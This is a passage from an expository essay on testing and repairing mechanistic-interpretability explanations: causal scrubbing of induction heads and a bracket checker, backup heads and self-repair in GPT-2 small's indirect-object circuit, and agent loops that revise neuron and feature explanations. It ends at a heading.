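The current-token repair scores five points lower than the exempt-heads repair but makes a stronger claim. It forbids the three heads from affecting the queries in any way that depends on where else they attend, which the exempt-heads repair allowed. When the researchers tested this, the score for queries fell only from 98% to 97%. Most of the five-point loss comes from the keys, for which they returned to the three-token version. Compared with that version, the current-token repair scores ten points higher and uses no more words of the real text. It is the only one of the four repairs that passes all three questions, but it does so only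 in comparison with its immediate predecessors, and it still forbids less than the textbook account did.

Even this success is not a fully independent test, because the researchers scored every version on the same selected tokens and paired each text with the same unrelated text throughout. This makes the versions easier to compare, but doesn't show whether they hold elsewhere. The researchers also mention that scores are lower when they include all tokens. They describe the post as mostly pedagogical, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed attempt at confirmation.

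They also tried a fifth version, which adds a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or a quotation mark. It raised the joint score from 86% to 89%. They took the rule from the head's attention, so it does more than list the prompts that failed. But it permits fewer replacements than the current-token repair, and they called this version clearly somewhat wrong.

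### Two tests that could have settled it

Testing the three-token repair requires texts in which the same word has two different continuations. A text might contain "red lamp stone", later "blue lamp glass", and end with "red lamp". Under the textbook account, only "lamp" matters for the match, so the induction heads should attend equally to "stone" and "glass" once researchers put each phrase first equally often. If longer matches count for more, the heads should favour "stone". With random words, the network can't predict the continuation from patterns in ordinary English. A clear result would count against one account or the other.

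Testing the current-token repair requires texts in which the three heads often attend to tokens that differ from the current one. At "GOP", for example, one of them attends to earlier occurrences of "Democratic" and "Party". The researchers could collect new texts with many such cases and replace what the three heads send to the induction heads' queries with the output of a short program that reads only the current token. If the repair is right, the loss should hardly change. If the loss rises by more than a limit the researchers set beforehand, the repair is wrong, but this result would not refute the exempt-heads repair.

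### What later research found about induction heads

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues at Redwood (2023) returned to what appears to be the same network. They tested on all tokens, rather than a selection, in 100,000 texts that the network had not seen in training. They also used a stricter score, which counts every change in a token's loss, up or down. The textbook account scored 28.2%. Letting the first-layer heads transform the relevant tokens raised the score to 48.6%, and a three-token window raised it to 55.2%.

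The repairs therefore helped in the same order as before, but left much more unexplained. When the researchers looked at the tokens where their account failed, they found that one of the two induction heads also raises the probability of words that have appeared before, even when the words around them don't match. They call this *parroting*. Choosing tokens where induction helps may have hidden this in the earlier study.

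If the heads parrot, the three-token account should do worse where repeated words help for reasons other than induction. In the paper's figures, the account explained about 76% of the heads' effect on tokens where induction helps and 46% on tokens where copying an earlier word helps. Allowing for parroting raised the overall score to 73.5%. The percentages are rough, because the all-token figures in the comparison by token type imply 44% for an account that the paper scores at 55.2% elsewhere.

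Studies of other networks have since supported the role of longer matches. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two induction heads in GPT-2 small by the features most associated with each. One mainly handled matches of two or more tokens, and the other handled shorter ones. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) examined all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to one matching token, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches. This is close to the proposed lamp test, but on a different network. The paper also shows that match length isn't the whole mechanism. For the heads that copy from further back in a text, a rule that always picks the longest match chose the same earlier occurrence as the head only about half the time.

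D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, make a more precise claim. They proved that a two-layer transformer can give each earlier position a weight of

e^(sum of βᵣ over the matching tokens),

where βᵣ is a constant for the token r places back in the context. If two tokens count and both constants are 1, a full match gets a weight of e², or about 7.4, a match on one token gets 2.7, and no match gets 1. With very large constants, only full matches matter. The predicted attention patterns appeared in transformers trained on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. This claim forbids far more than the statement that the last three tokens matter, because it specifies how partial matches combine.

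Other work confirms that induction heads are important without settling how they work. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zero-ablating all the induction heads reduced two small Qwen models to chance accuracy on an artificial prediction task, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still repeats the textbook account that the two kinds of heads are sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model, though it says that larger models are more complicated. Two heads can be enough to continue a repeated pattern, but the Redwood results show that trained induction heads use more than that, even in a two-layer model.

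### The bracket checker

Redwood's companion study applied causal scrubbing to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The researchers thought that two heads check whether there are as many opening as closing brackets, and that a third checks whether every opening bracket has a closing one after it. This account scored 88%.

They then revised the role of the two counting heads to include checking that the sequence starts with an opening bracket, and the score rose to 93%. Unlike most of the induction repairs, this one permits new replacements as well as ruling some out. For example, ")(" passes the count and "((" fails it, so the old account didn't allow the heads' output on one to replace their output on the other. The new account allows this because both sequences fail the revised check.

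If the new role had been wrong, these replacements could have made the network worse at recognising unbalanced sequences. Instead, the loss on those sequences fell from 0.25 to 0.18, and on balanced ones from 1.31 to 0.65. The repair passes on all three questions. The researchers got the idea from a plot of the heads' effects on similar sequences, so the result was not a complete surprise, but they had found it hard to tell from the plot how the loss on unbalanced sequences would change.

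Finer claims did less well. When the researchers combined detailed accounts of how both checks work, the score fell to 72%, with a loss of 1.22. In a later comment they pointed out that this is worse than a constant guess. Since 26% of the sequences are balanced, a model that always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573.

The 72% looks good because the score starts from a loss of 4.30, which the researchers got by shuffling the network's answers among the sequences. The network is very confident, so its shuffled answers are often confidently wrong. Starting from the constant guess instead changes the scores considerably:

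| Account | Loss | Score from shuffled answers | Score from a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Count and first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Detailed account of both checks | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The researchers replied that the detailed account still preserves information, because the altered network remains confident and incurs a large loss when it is wrong. They expected the network to beat a constant guess if its confidence were adjusted. Its accuracy of 82% supports them, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The method's appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, warns that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction, so the 72% should not be read as the share of the network that the account explains.

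### False explanations that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known, and some false explanations passed. The method did perform well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, where explanations with the wrong order generally scored worse the more steps they misdescribed.

One reason is *cancellation*. Suppose a network has losses of 1 and 3 on two tokens, and the replacements change them to 3 and 1. The average is still 2, so the explanation gets a perfect score although it is wrong about both tokens. This is mainly a danger when the network makes errors, as every language model does. The stricter score Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used avoids cancellation by counting a change of 2 for each token.

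An explanation can also pass because it is too vague. One of the programs compares 1/x₀ with 1/x₁, but the explanation "it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁" gets a perfect score. The two give the same answers for positive numbers, though the program's steps are different. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) traces this to the replacements, which can't change anything that is equivalent under the explanation. The researchers can reduce the problem by describing the individual steps, as with the current-token repair.

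Incomplete explanations can pass too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With five components, an explanation that names any three gets a perfect score, even though it omits two that do the same thing.

The method is thorough in that it intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes. Yet *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks it as the most permissive of three related ways to test such explanations. The developer who described scrubbing as a strong prediction also suggested a harder version, in which the tester searches for the permitted replacements that make the explanation look worst. Someone other than the proponents of a repaired explanation could do that search.

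## Worked case: the indirect-object circuit

One of the most studied circuit explanations describes how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have repaired it twice, once because an ablation reduced performance less than expected and once because the network could answer prompts for which the stated algorithm gives no answer.

### The circuit and its algorithm

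Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates. In each prompt the giver (John) appears twice and the recipient (Mary) once. Over 100,000 prompts, the recipient's logit was 3.56 higher than the giver's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues proposed that the network follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
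2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They assigned these steps to 26 of the network's 144 heads:

| Group | Heads | Stated role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
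| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to send the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

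Several of these roles are precise enough to fail a test. For example, the inhibition heads' signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues patched in signals with one or both parts inverted, and found that the logit difference was roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each factor is 1 for the normal signal and −1 for the inverted one. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30, and they measured −3.16. The network therefore relies more on where the repeated name stood than on which name it was.

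A different kind of experiment points to the same heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* used twelve new templates and swapped the outputs of heads at the final position between prompts that repeat different names. The smallest set of heads that passed the paper's threshold of 0.9 was three of the four inhibition heads. No pair of heads in the network scored above 0.466.

### Three criteria

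Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. They ran it alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that mention three different people. These averages still contain the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is or whether any name has occurred twice.

On *faithfulness*, the circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the network's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the network's value, the figure that other researchers later rescored. On *completeness*, the circuit and the network had similar logit differences after random sets or whole groups of heads were removed from both, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09. All 26 heads met the *minimality* requirement that removing a head changes the result once certain others have been removed, though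 for two of the backup heads the change was only about 1% of 3.56.

A smaller circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, scored within 0.1 of the network, closer than the full circuit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the extra heads made the explanation worse. The argument for including them comes from completeness, because removing a whole group of heads from both the smaller circuit and the network lowered the circuit's score much more.

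### Why the backup heads looked ad hoc

Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then searched the ablated network for heads that directly affected the output, and named eight of them backup name movers.

An assessor in 2022 had good reasons to be suspicious. A part that becomes active only after an ablation is convenient to propose, because nothing the intact network does can contradict it. Wang and colleagues had found the eight heads by looking for the compensation the heads were meant to explain, and they called their 2% effect cut-off arbitrary. The heads also had little in common. Four behaved like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the giver's name, and one attended to the giver's second mention and wrote against it.

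In the original paper's one check, removing six of the backups from a circuit that already lacked the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.11 to 0.81. But the researchers had selected these heads for their effect after the same ablation, so this result was very likely.

Still, the repair named particular heads, so it could be tested later. If those heads compensate for the loss of the name movers, then keeping their output fixed during the ablation should reduce performance. They should also respond to the loss of the name movers but not to other, equally harmful damage. Until someone checked these predictions, the proposal was testable but untested, as the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses were before anyone had looked for the planets.

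Wang and colleagues also guessed that the network may have learned to compensate for missing parts because of *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. This guess is testable too, since it suggests that networks trained without dropout should not compensate.

### Self-repair in other networks

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers do compensate for ablated attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they ablated the attention heads one layer at a time and measured how the later layers changed. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

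McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout might still strengthen it in GPT-2 small. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task increased the self-repair of one name mover, and suggests, without testing it, that dropout contributed. The failure of the dropout hypothesis does not count against the claim that the backup heads compensate, because that claim doesn't depend on why they developed.

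In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation. The general finding that networks repair themselves is therefore not enough to explain why any particular ablation had a disappointing result.

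Part of the effect needs no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the formula

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect,

where r is the old divisor over the new one. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so 0.19 of the lost 0.5 comes back although no other component has changed its output. They estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

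### Testing the eight heads

Normalisation is therefore a rival explanation for the drop of only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested it by fixing the divisors at their normal values. Removing the name movers still increased the effect of ablating the eight backup heads, by about 80% as much as when the divisors could change. Rescaling therefore cannot account for most of the backup heads' response.

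The researchers also ran both tests that the backup hypothesis implies. On the paper's prompts, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. To check that these heads respond to the name movers in particular, the researchers ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The paper's ranking method had found the backup heads with a score of 0.94, but its score then fell to 0.40, worse than guessing.

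Either result could have contradicted the hypothesis. But another result in the same paper is a reason to revise the list of heads. The paper's method selected eight heads without using the published labels, and holding those heads at their normal outputs caused a drop of 0.90, larger than the drop from holding the original eight.

Besides the backups, the two negative name movers also compensate when the name movers are ablated. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero). When earlier parts of the network predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to that token and lowers its logit. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary text. Ablating the name movers leaves the head with less to suppress, so it lowers the right answer's logit by less.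 McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads on the indirect-object task to the two negative name movers. Their account is well supported because they derived it from the head's weights and its behaviour on ordinary text before applying it to this task.

### Whether the backups were ever dormant

The claim that the backups act only after an ablation has not held up as well. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact network. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text the same heads sometimes copy names with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the input that the name movers receive, the heads also copied names on the indirect-object task. This suggests the backups are ordinary name movers that do less once earlier heads have written the name.

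Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components constantly oppose or support an earlier one, and that an ablation reveals this reaction rather than switching anything on. To test this, they gradually changed the output of two name movers from its normal value to its value on a prompt with the names exchanged. A head that switches on should show no change up to some point and then a rise, while a standing reaction should change steadily throughout.

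They could test ten heads in the last two layers. Seven followed a straight line, each helping the right answer more, or hindering it less, as the name movers' signal weakened. Head 10.7 reacted seven times as strongly as any other. The ten included six of the original backup heads. Four of these followed a straight line, and two showed no measurable response.

Their fitted lines also predicted the results at intermediate settings that the researchers had left out of the fit. Only two of 40 averages differed from the predictions by more than two standard errors, though Ahmad and colleagues point out that a gentle curve might have predicted them equally well. The classification of individual heads is less secure. Without the measurements at the normal setting, two of the seven heads no longer qualify, and another qualifies wrongly, since the change can't reach it. The experiment is good evidence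 against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for an exact law.

The backup repair should be kept but reworded, judging by the three questions in the working version of Popper's rule. Researchers have tested and confirmed that named later heads compensate for part of the loss, so rejecting the repair in 2022 because it looked ad hoc would have been a mistake. But "backup" describes these heads badly, because it implies that they were dormant before the loss, and they seem to have been active all along.

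### Repeating both names

The other counterexample came from new prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John's second mention. Both names now occur twice, so step 2 removes both and step 3 has nothing to output. In another version, Mary occurs three times. They measured the logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind:

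| Prompt | Whole network | Circuit alone | Circuit / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| Recipient mentioned twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| Recipient mentioned three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

Nainani and colleagues say the network chooses the recipient about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. This figure appears to be a probability calculated from the average logit difference, not the share of correct answers, because a difference of 2.118 means odds of about 8.3 to 1, or 89%. Either way, the network does something that the algorithm does not describe.

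Wang and colleagues had already tried prompts like these, reasoning that if the network relies on detecting repetition, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the network gave the giver's name a higher logit than the recipient's 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the giver again did not lower the difference (3.64), so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop.

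Their experiment confirms a prediction derived from the roles of the duplicate-token and inhibition heads, and few rival accounts would have predicted so large a fall. But if the network removed both names and then guessed, as the algorithm is worded, the logit difference should have been near zero rather than 1.23, and the giver should have won about half the time. Wang and colleagues said that they did not fully understand these prompts and that the prompts were outside their analysis. The result therefore refutes the algorithm as a general account of how the network finds the recipient, but not as a description of what the network does on the original templates.

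### How the ablation supplied the answer

The circuit's own results are stranger because it outperforms the whole network on both kinds of new prompt, even though its algorithm gives no answer on them. Someone looking only for high scores might conclude that the circuit works even better than its discoverers thought.

Nainani and colleagues traced the high scores to the ablation. In the original prompts, only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from other names. In the new prompts, averaging out everything outside the circuit removes the signal from the second "Mary" that the full network would detect. The circuit can then detect only the repeated "John", so its inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

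The researchers have in effect given the circuit information about which name is wrong. The attention patterns support this diagnosis. In the whole network, inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The Duhem problem is whether to blame the explanation or the test, and here both are partly at fault. The test is responsible for the circuit's success, but the explanation also falls short, because the whole network, with nothing ablated, gave answers that the algorithm can't produce.

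Researchers could test the diagnosis further by keeping the connections from the second "Mary" and averaging out those from the second "John". The isolated circuit should then favour "John". If it still favours "Mary", something besides the choice of connections must be producing the right answer.

### Judging the added connections

Nainani and colleagues repaired the explanation by keeping all 26 heads and adding to the original circuit's 110 connections. For prompts that mention the recipient twice, they added ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads. For a third mention, they added another ten of the same kind. They report that the two resulting circuits share 92% and 85% of their connections with the original.

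These percentages are weak evidence that the network reuses the circuit. Adding any ten connections to the original 110 gives an overlap of 110/120, or 92%. A separate search by path patching gives better evidence. It found the same inhibition heads and no new name movers, and the heads that detect repetition had the opposite effect on the answer when the signal came from the second "Mary". These results are what one would expect if the same machinery handles both names.

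The improvement in fit is uneven:

| Prompt | Network | Original circuit (gap) | Repaired circuit (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient mentioned twice | 2.118 | 2.722 (0.60) | 1.621 (0.50) |
| Recipient mentioned three times | 1.227 | 3.174 (1.95) | 0.974 (0.25) |

For two mentions, the repaired circuit is hardly closer to the network than the original was, and it errs in the other direction. The researchers had also tried connections from various words and kept those that brought the circuit closest to the network, so neither gap is an independent test.

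Even so, the repair is not ad hoc. It extends the explanation to new prompts, though excluding them would have been easier, by applying the rule that every repeated mention of a name feeds the same heads. This rule could have failed on the prompts with three mentions, but it fitted them. It also forbids results that the original account allowed. For example, blocking the connections from the second "Mary" in the otherwise intact network should raise the logit difference, because those connections work against the right answer.

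When both names occurred twice, their order affected the logit difference, a result that apparently played no part in choosing the connections. In the whole network, the logit difference was 2.829 when the recipient came first and 1.199 when the giver did. In the repaired circuit, the figures were 2.485 and 0.927, nearly the same gap. This match supports the repaired circuit, but it would favour it over the original only if the original did not show the same pattern.

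### What is left of the algorithm

The claims about the heads have held up better than the three steps. The network still detects repeated names, and the name movers still copy the name they attend to most. But the new prompts rule out "remove every name that occurs more than once" as step 2. They fit a version in which each repetition weakens a name and the network outputs whichever name is weakened less. That version explains why further mentions of "Mary" lower the logit difference, but not why "Mary" usually wins when both names occur twice.

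The inhibition heads may be part of the answer. Two of the four, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the whole network. Nainani and colleagues also point to head 2.2, a previous-token head that attends about twice as much to whichever name came first. They call it a key decision point, but attention alone doesn't show that it affects the output. A direct test would be to patch in the head's output from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. If head 2.2 causes the order effect, the logit difference on prompts that mention the recipient first should fall from about 2.8 towards 1.2.

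## When a language model does the revising

People had to think of each repair to the induction and indirect-object circuits. Language models can now do this work in a loop: they propose an explanation for part of a network, look for inputs that contradict it, rewrite it and test it again. Most systems that do this explain single neurons or sparse-autoencoder features instead of circuits, so an explanation usually describes the text that activates the neuron or feature. We still have to decide when to accept a revision.

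### OpenAI's loop

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP computes, and it activates when that number is above zero. The loop has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages labelled with the neuron's activations and writes an explanation, such as "days of the week".
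2. Given only the explanation, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token in a set of passages.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the explanation's score.
4. GPT-4 suggests possible counterexamples, the program runs them through GPT-2, and GPT-4 revises the explanation to take account of the activations.

Popper would have approved of the search for counterexamples. OpenAI reports that this search raised the explanations' scores, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* describes the explanations as somewhat better.

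However, a higher score does not guarantee a better explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests a sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words and phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the words and phrases that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron that supposedly responds to the names of scientists and artists responded to Einstein but not to Stephen Hawking.

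The score misses such errors because it uses only ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is explained as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Deleting "and 2001" would be a correct repair but would almost never raise the score.

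Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the network's answers. If a neuron represents years, giving it the value it has for 2000 while the network reads "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found no single neuron that could change the answer this way, so they replaced the values of many neurons at once. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones, while neurons chosen because their activations matched the relevant tokens had far more. An explanation revised to fit a neuron's activations can therefore be wrong about what the neuron does.

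### Agents that design their own tests

More recent systems use *agents*, language models that choose experiments and use the results to decide what to do next. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four explanations of a feature. For each one, its agent writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or refines the explanation. A fourth outcome, misleadingly called "refute", applies when a result directly contradicts the explanation. In that case the agent keeps the explanation and tries another text. It rejects an explanation only after repeated failures. At the end, the agent reviews the evidence up to three times and can request more tests.

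*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows up to ten rounds of revision. Its agent describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are related. To score the description of the input, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates.

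| System | Measure | Before revision, or rival method | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Share of newly written sentences that activate the feature | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Han and colleagues | Correlation with activations on held-out text | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Liu and colleagues, starting from known examples | Input score | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, starting from single tokens | Input score | 72.7% | 88.5% |

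The figures for Han and colleagues are averages over twelve combinations of model and layer, with ten features in each. They compare the agent's explanations with those on Neuronpedia, a public website, so they don't isolate the effect of revision. The agent tests its explanations by writing text to activate the feature, and the larger gain is on the measure that more closely resembles this test. The two measures have different scales, but we would expect this pattern if part of the gain came from practice on the test.

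*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) allows four revisions of each explanation and ranks all the versions on seven measures. A revised version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper presents this as a consistent improvement, but if all five versions were equally good, one of the four revisions would still come first 80% of the time. With only two revisions, the figure would be 67%. A fairer test would compare the original with the last revision alone, on new prompts.

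Some of the revisions are clearly more informative than the originals. The original explanation of one feature mentioned "knowledge and understanding" in technology, while all four revisions identified informal French. In *NeuronScope* (2026), average scores for 20 neurons rose over the early revisions and levelled off after about five. That is a reason to stop revising, but it doesn't show that the explanations are right, because scores also level off when a system has run out of ways to fit the test.

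Revision has helped less with circuits. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to find each component's role. In each round, the agent stated three to five hypotheses and chose experiments such as patching. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. The same language model, given a fixed set of results and one attempt, matched the published roles about as well as the agent did.

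### Twenty chances to pass

Suppose a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing a check by luck. If a system tries 20 wrong explanations and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If an original explanation and four revisions each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. With ten revisions, it is 43%. Anyone who sees only the successful explanation might still think it had a 5% chance of passing by luck.

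Real revisions are not independent. Versions that differ by a few words tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the risk of a misleadingly high score. But a language model that is shown its mistakes can write the next revision to fit them, and this increases the risk. Suppose an explanation is right on 14 of 20 test sentences, and the model raises its score to 100% by adding one exception for each of the other six. If those exceptions never come up again, the explanation will still be right on only 70% of new sentences.

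Popper's worry about ad hoc repairs is more pressing when a language model revises the explanation, because the model can keep writing excuses for as long as someone pays for the computation, and readers may see only the last version. A person who defends a theory has to think of every excuse, and colleagues may notice when there are too many.

One explanation that Han and colleagues publish looks like the result of such a process. It describes a feature that responds to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to plurals or to words such as "hamster" and "Amsterdam". It also groups the three words by the letters "mstr" or "msta". If those letters are the rule, the feature should also respond to "farmstand". If the explanation is a list of examples, it gives no reason to expect that. Testing a few new words would show whether the agent had found a pattern or only recorded its examples.

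Exclusions are not always ad hoc. Neuronpedia described another feature as responding to the synchronisation of computer programs, especially locks. The agent's version limits this to code and excludes locks in ordinary language, such as the lock on a door. This exclusion covers a class of sentences, including many the agent never tried, so new sentences can refute it.

A system can also repair its test. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, when too few prompts activate the feature, the agent narrows the explanation and writes new prompts. When too many similar prompts activate it, the agent adds exclusions and writes harder prompts. For each new explanation, the system also recalculates the threshold for counting a feature as active. New prompts make the test harder to memorise, but the scores of 82.1% and 91.4% therefore come from different tests. To compare the versions fairly, researchers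 would have to test both on the same prompts with the same threshold.

Liu and colleagues then keep the round with the best results on the same measures that guided the revisions. If an explanation never improved and each score had an independent, normally distributed error of 5 points, the best of eleven scores would still average about 8 points higher than the first. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the system stops as soon as an explanation passes.

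### Safeguards and who uses them

Four safeguards address these problems:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Use in published systems |
|---|---|---|
| Keep counterexamples used for revision out of the scoring set | A revision gets no credit for fitting the result that prompted it | Han and colleagues do this for one of their two measures, with held-out text |
| Limit the explanation's length | Exceptions have to compete with general rules | The main accounts of the three feature agents describe no such limit |
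| Log every revision | Readers can count the attempts | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando log hypotheses, prompts and results, and Liu and colleagues keep a trace of each round |
| Run a final test on material the system has never seen | Luck and fitting during the search no longer help | The held-out text of Han and colleagues comes closest |

Liu and colleagues do use held-out features, but to test the advice their agent collects from successful revisions. This advice raised the share of new features that passed every check from 58% to 92%. The agent still revised its explanations of these features against the usual scores, so the result shows that it became better at passing the checks. A second language model repeated some of the judgments and agreed with 87% of the pass decisions for outputs and 80% of those for the relation between input and output. This guards against a lenient judge, but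 both judges were given the same evidence.

With a log, assessors can adjust the threshold for the number of attempts. If each of 20 attempts has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. An independent final test achieves much the same without a stricter threshold. In the example above, a wrong explanation passes the search 64% of the time and the final test 5% of the time, so it passes both about 3% of the time. This works only if the system runs the final test once, because revising the explanation after a failure makes the test part of the loop.

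Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* offers a method that lets researchers check their results repeatedly. It keeps a running measure of the evidence from ablations that a feature matters. The measure starts at 1, and if the feature does not matter, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researchers look. This guarantee applies to a claim that stays the same, so if the language model rewrites the claim after seeing the data, the measure has to start again at 1 with new data.

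The final test should also be hard. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select sentences that do not activate the feature but closely resemble those that do, because random sentences rarely expose an explanation that is too broad. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that supposedly represent reasoning. They insert individual tokens to check whether superficial cues activate the features, and use a language model to search for counterexamples. It also helps to compare results with chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

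For a language model, "never seen" must also mean absent from its training data. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles without running an experiment. An agent built on that model might therefore reproduce the published explanation from memory, so a match would not be an independent test. When the researchers mixed noise into the experimental results, the agent's accuracy fell sharply only once the noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent therefore used the evidence, but its success with moderate noise could have come from memory or skill.

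Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They measured how well groups of heads met this condition on a scale from −1 to 1. For the indirect-object circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. They suggest using the measure to choose between several runs of an agent, which is reasonable, but the chosen run then needs a different final test.

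### Running the code

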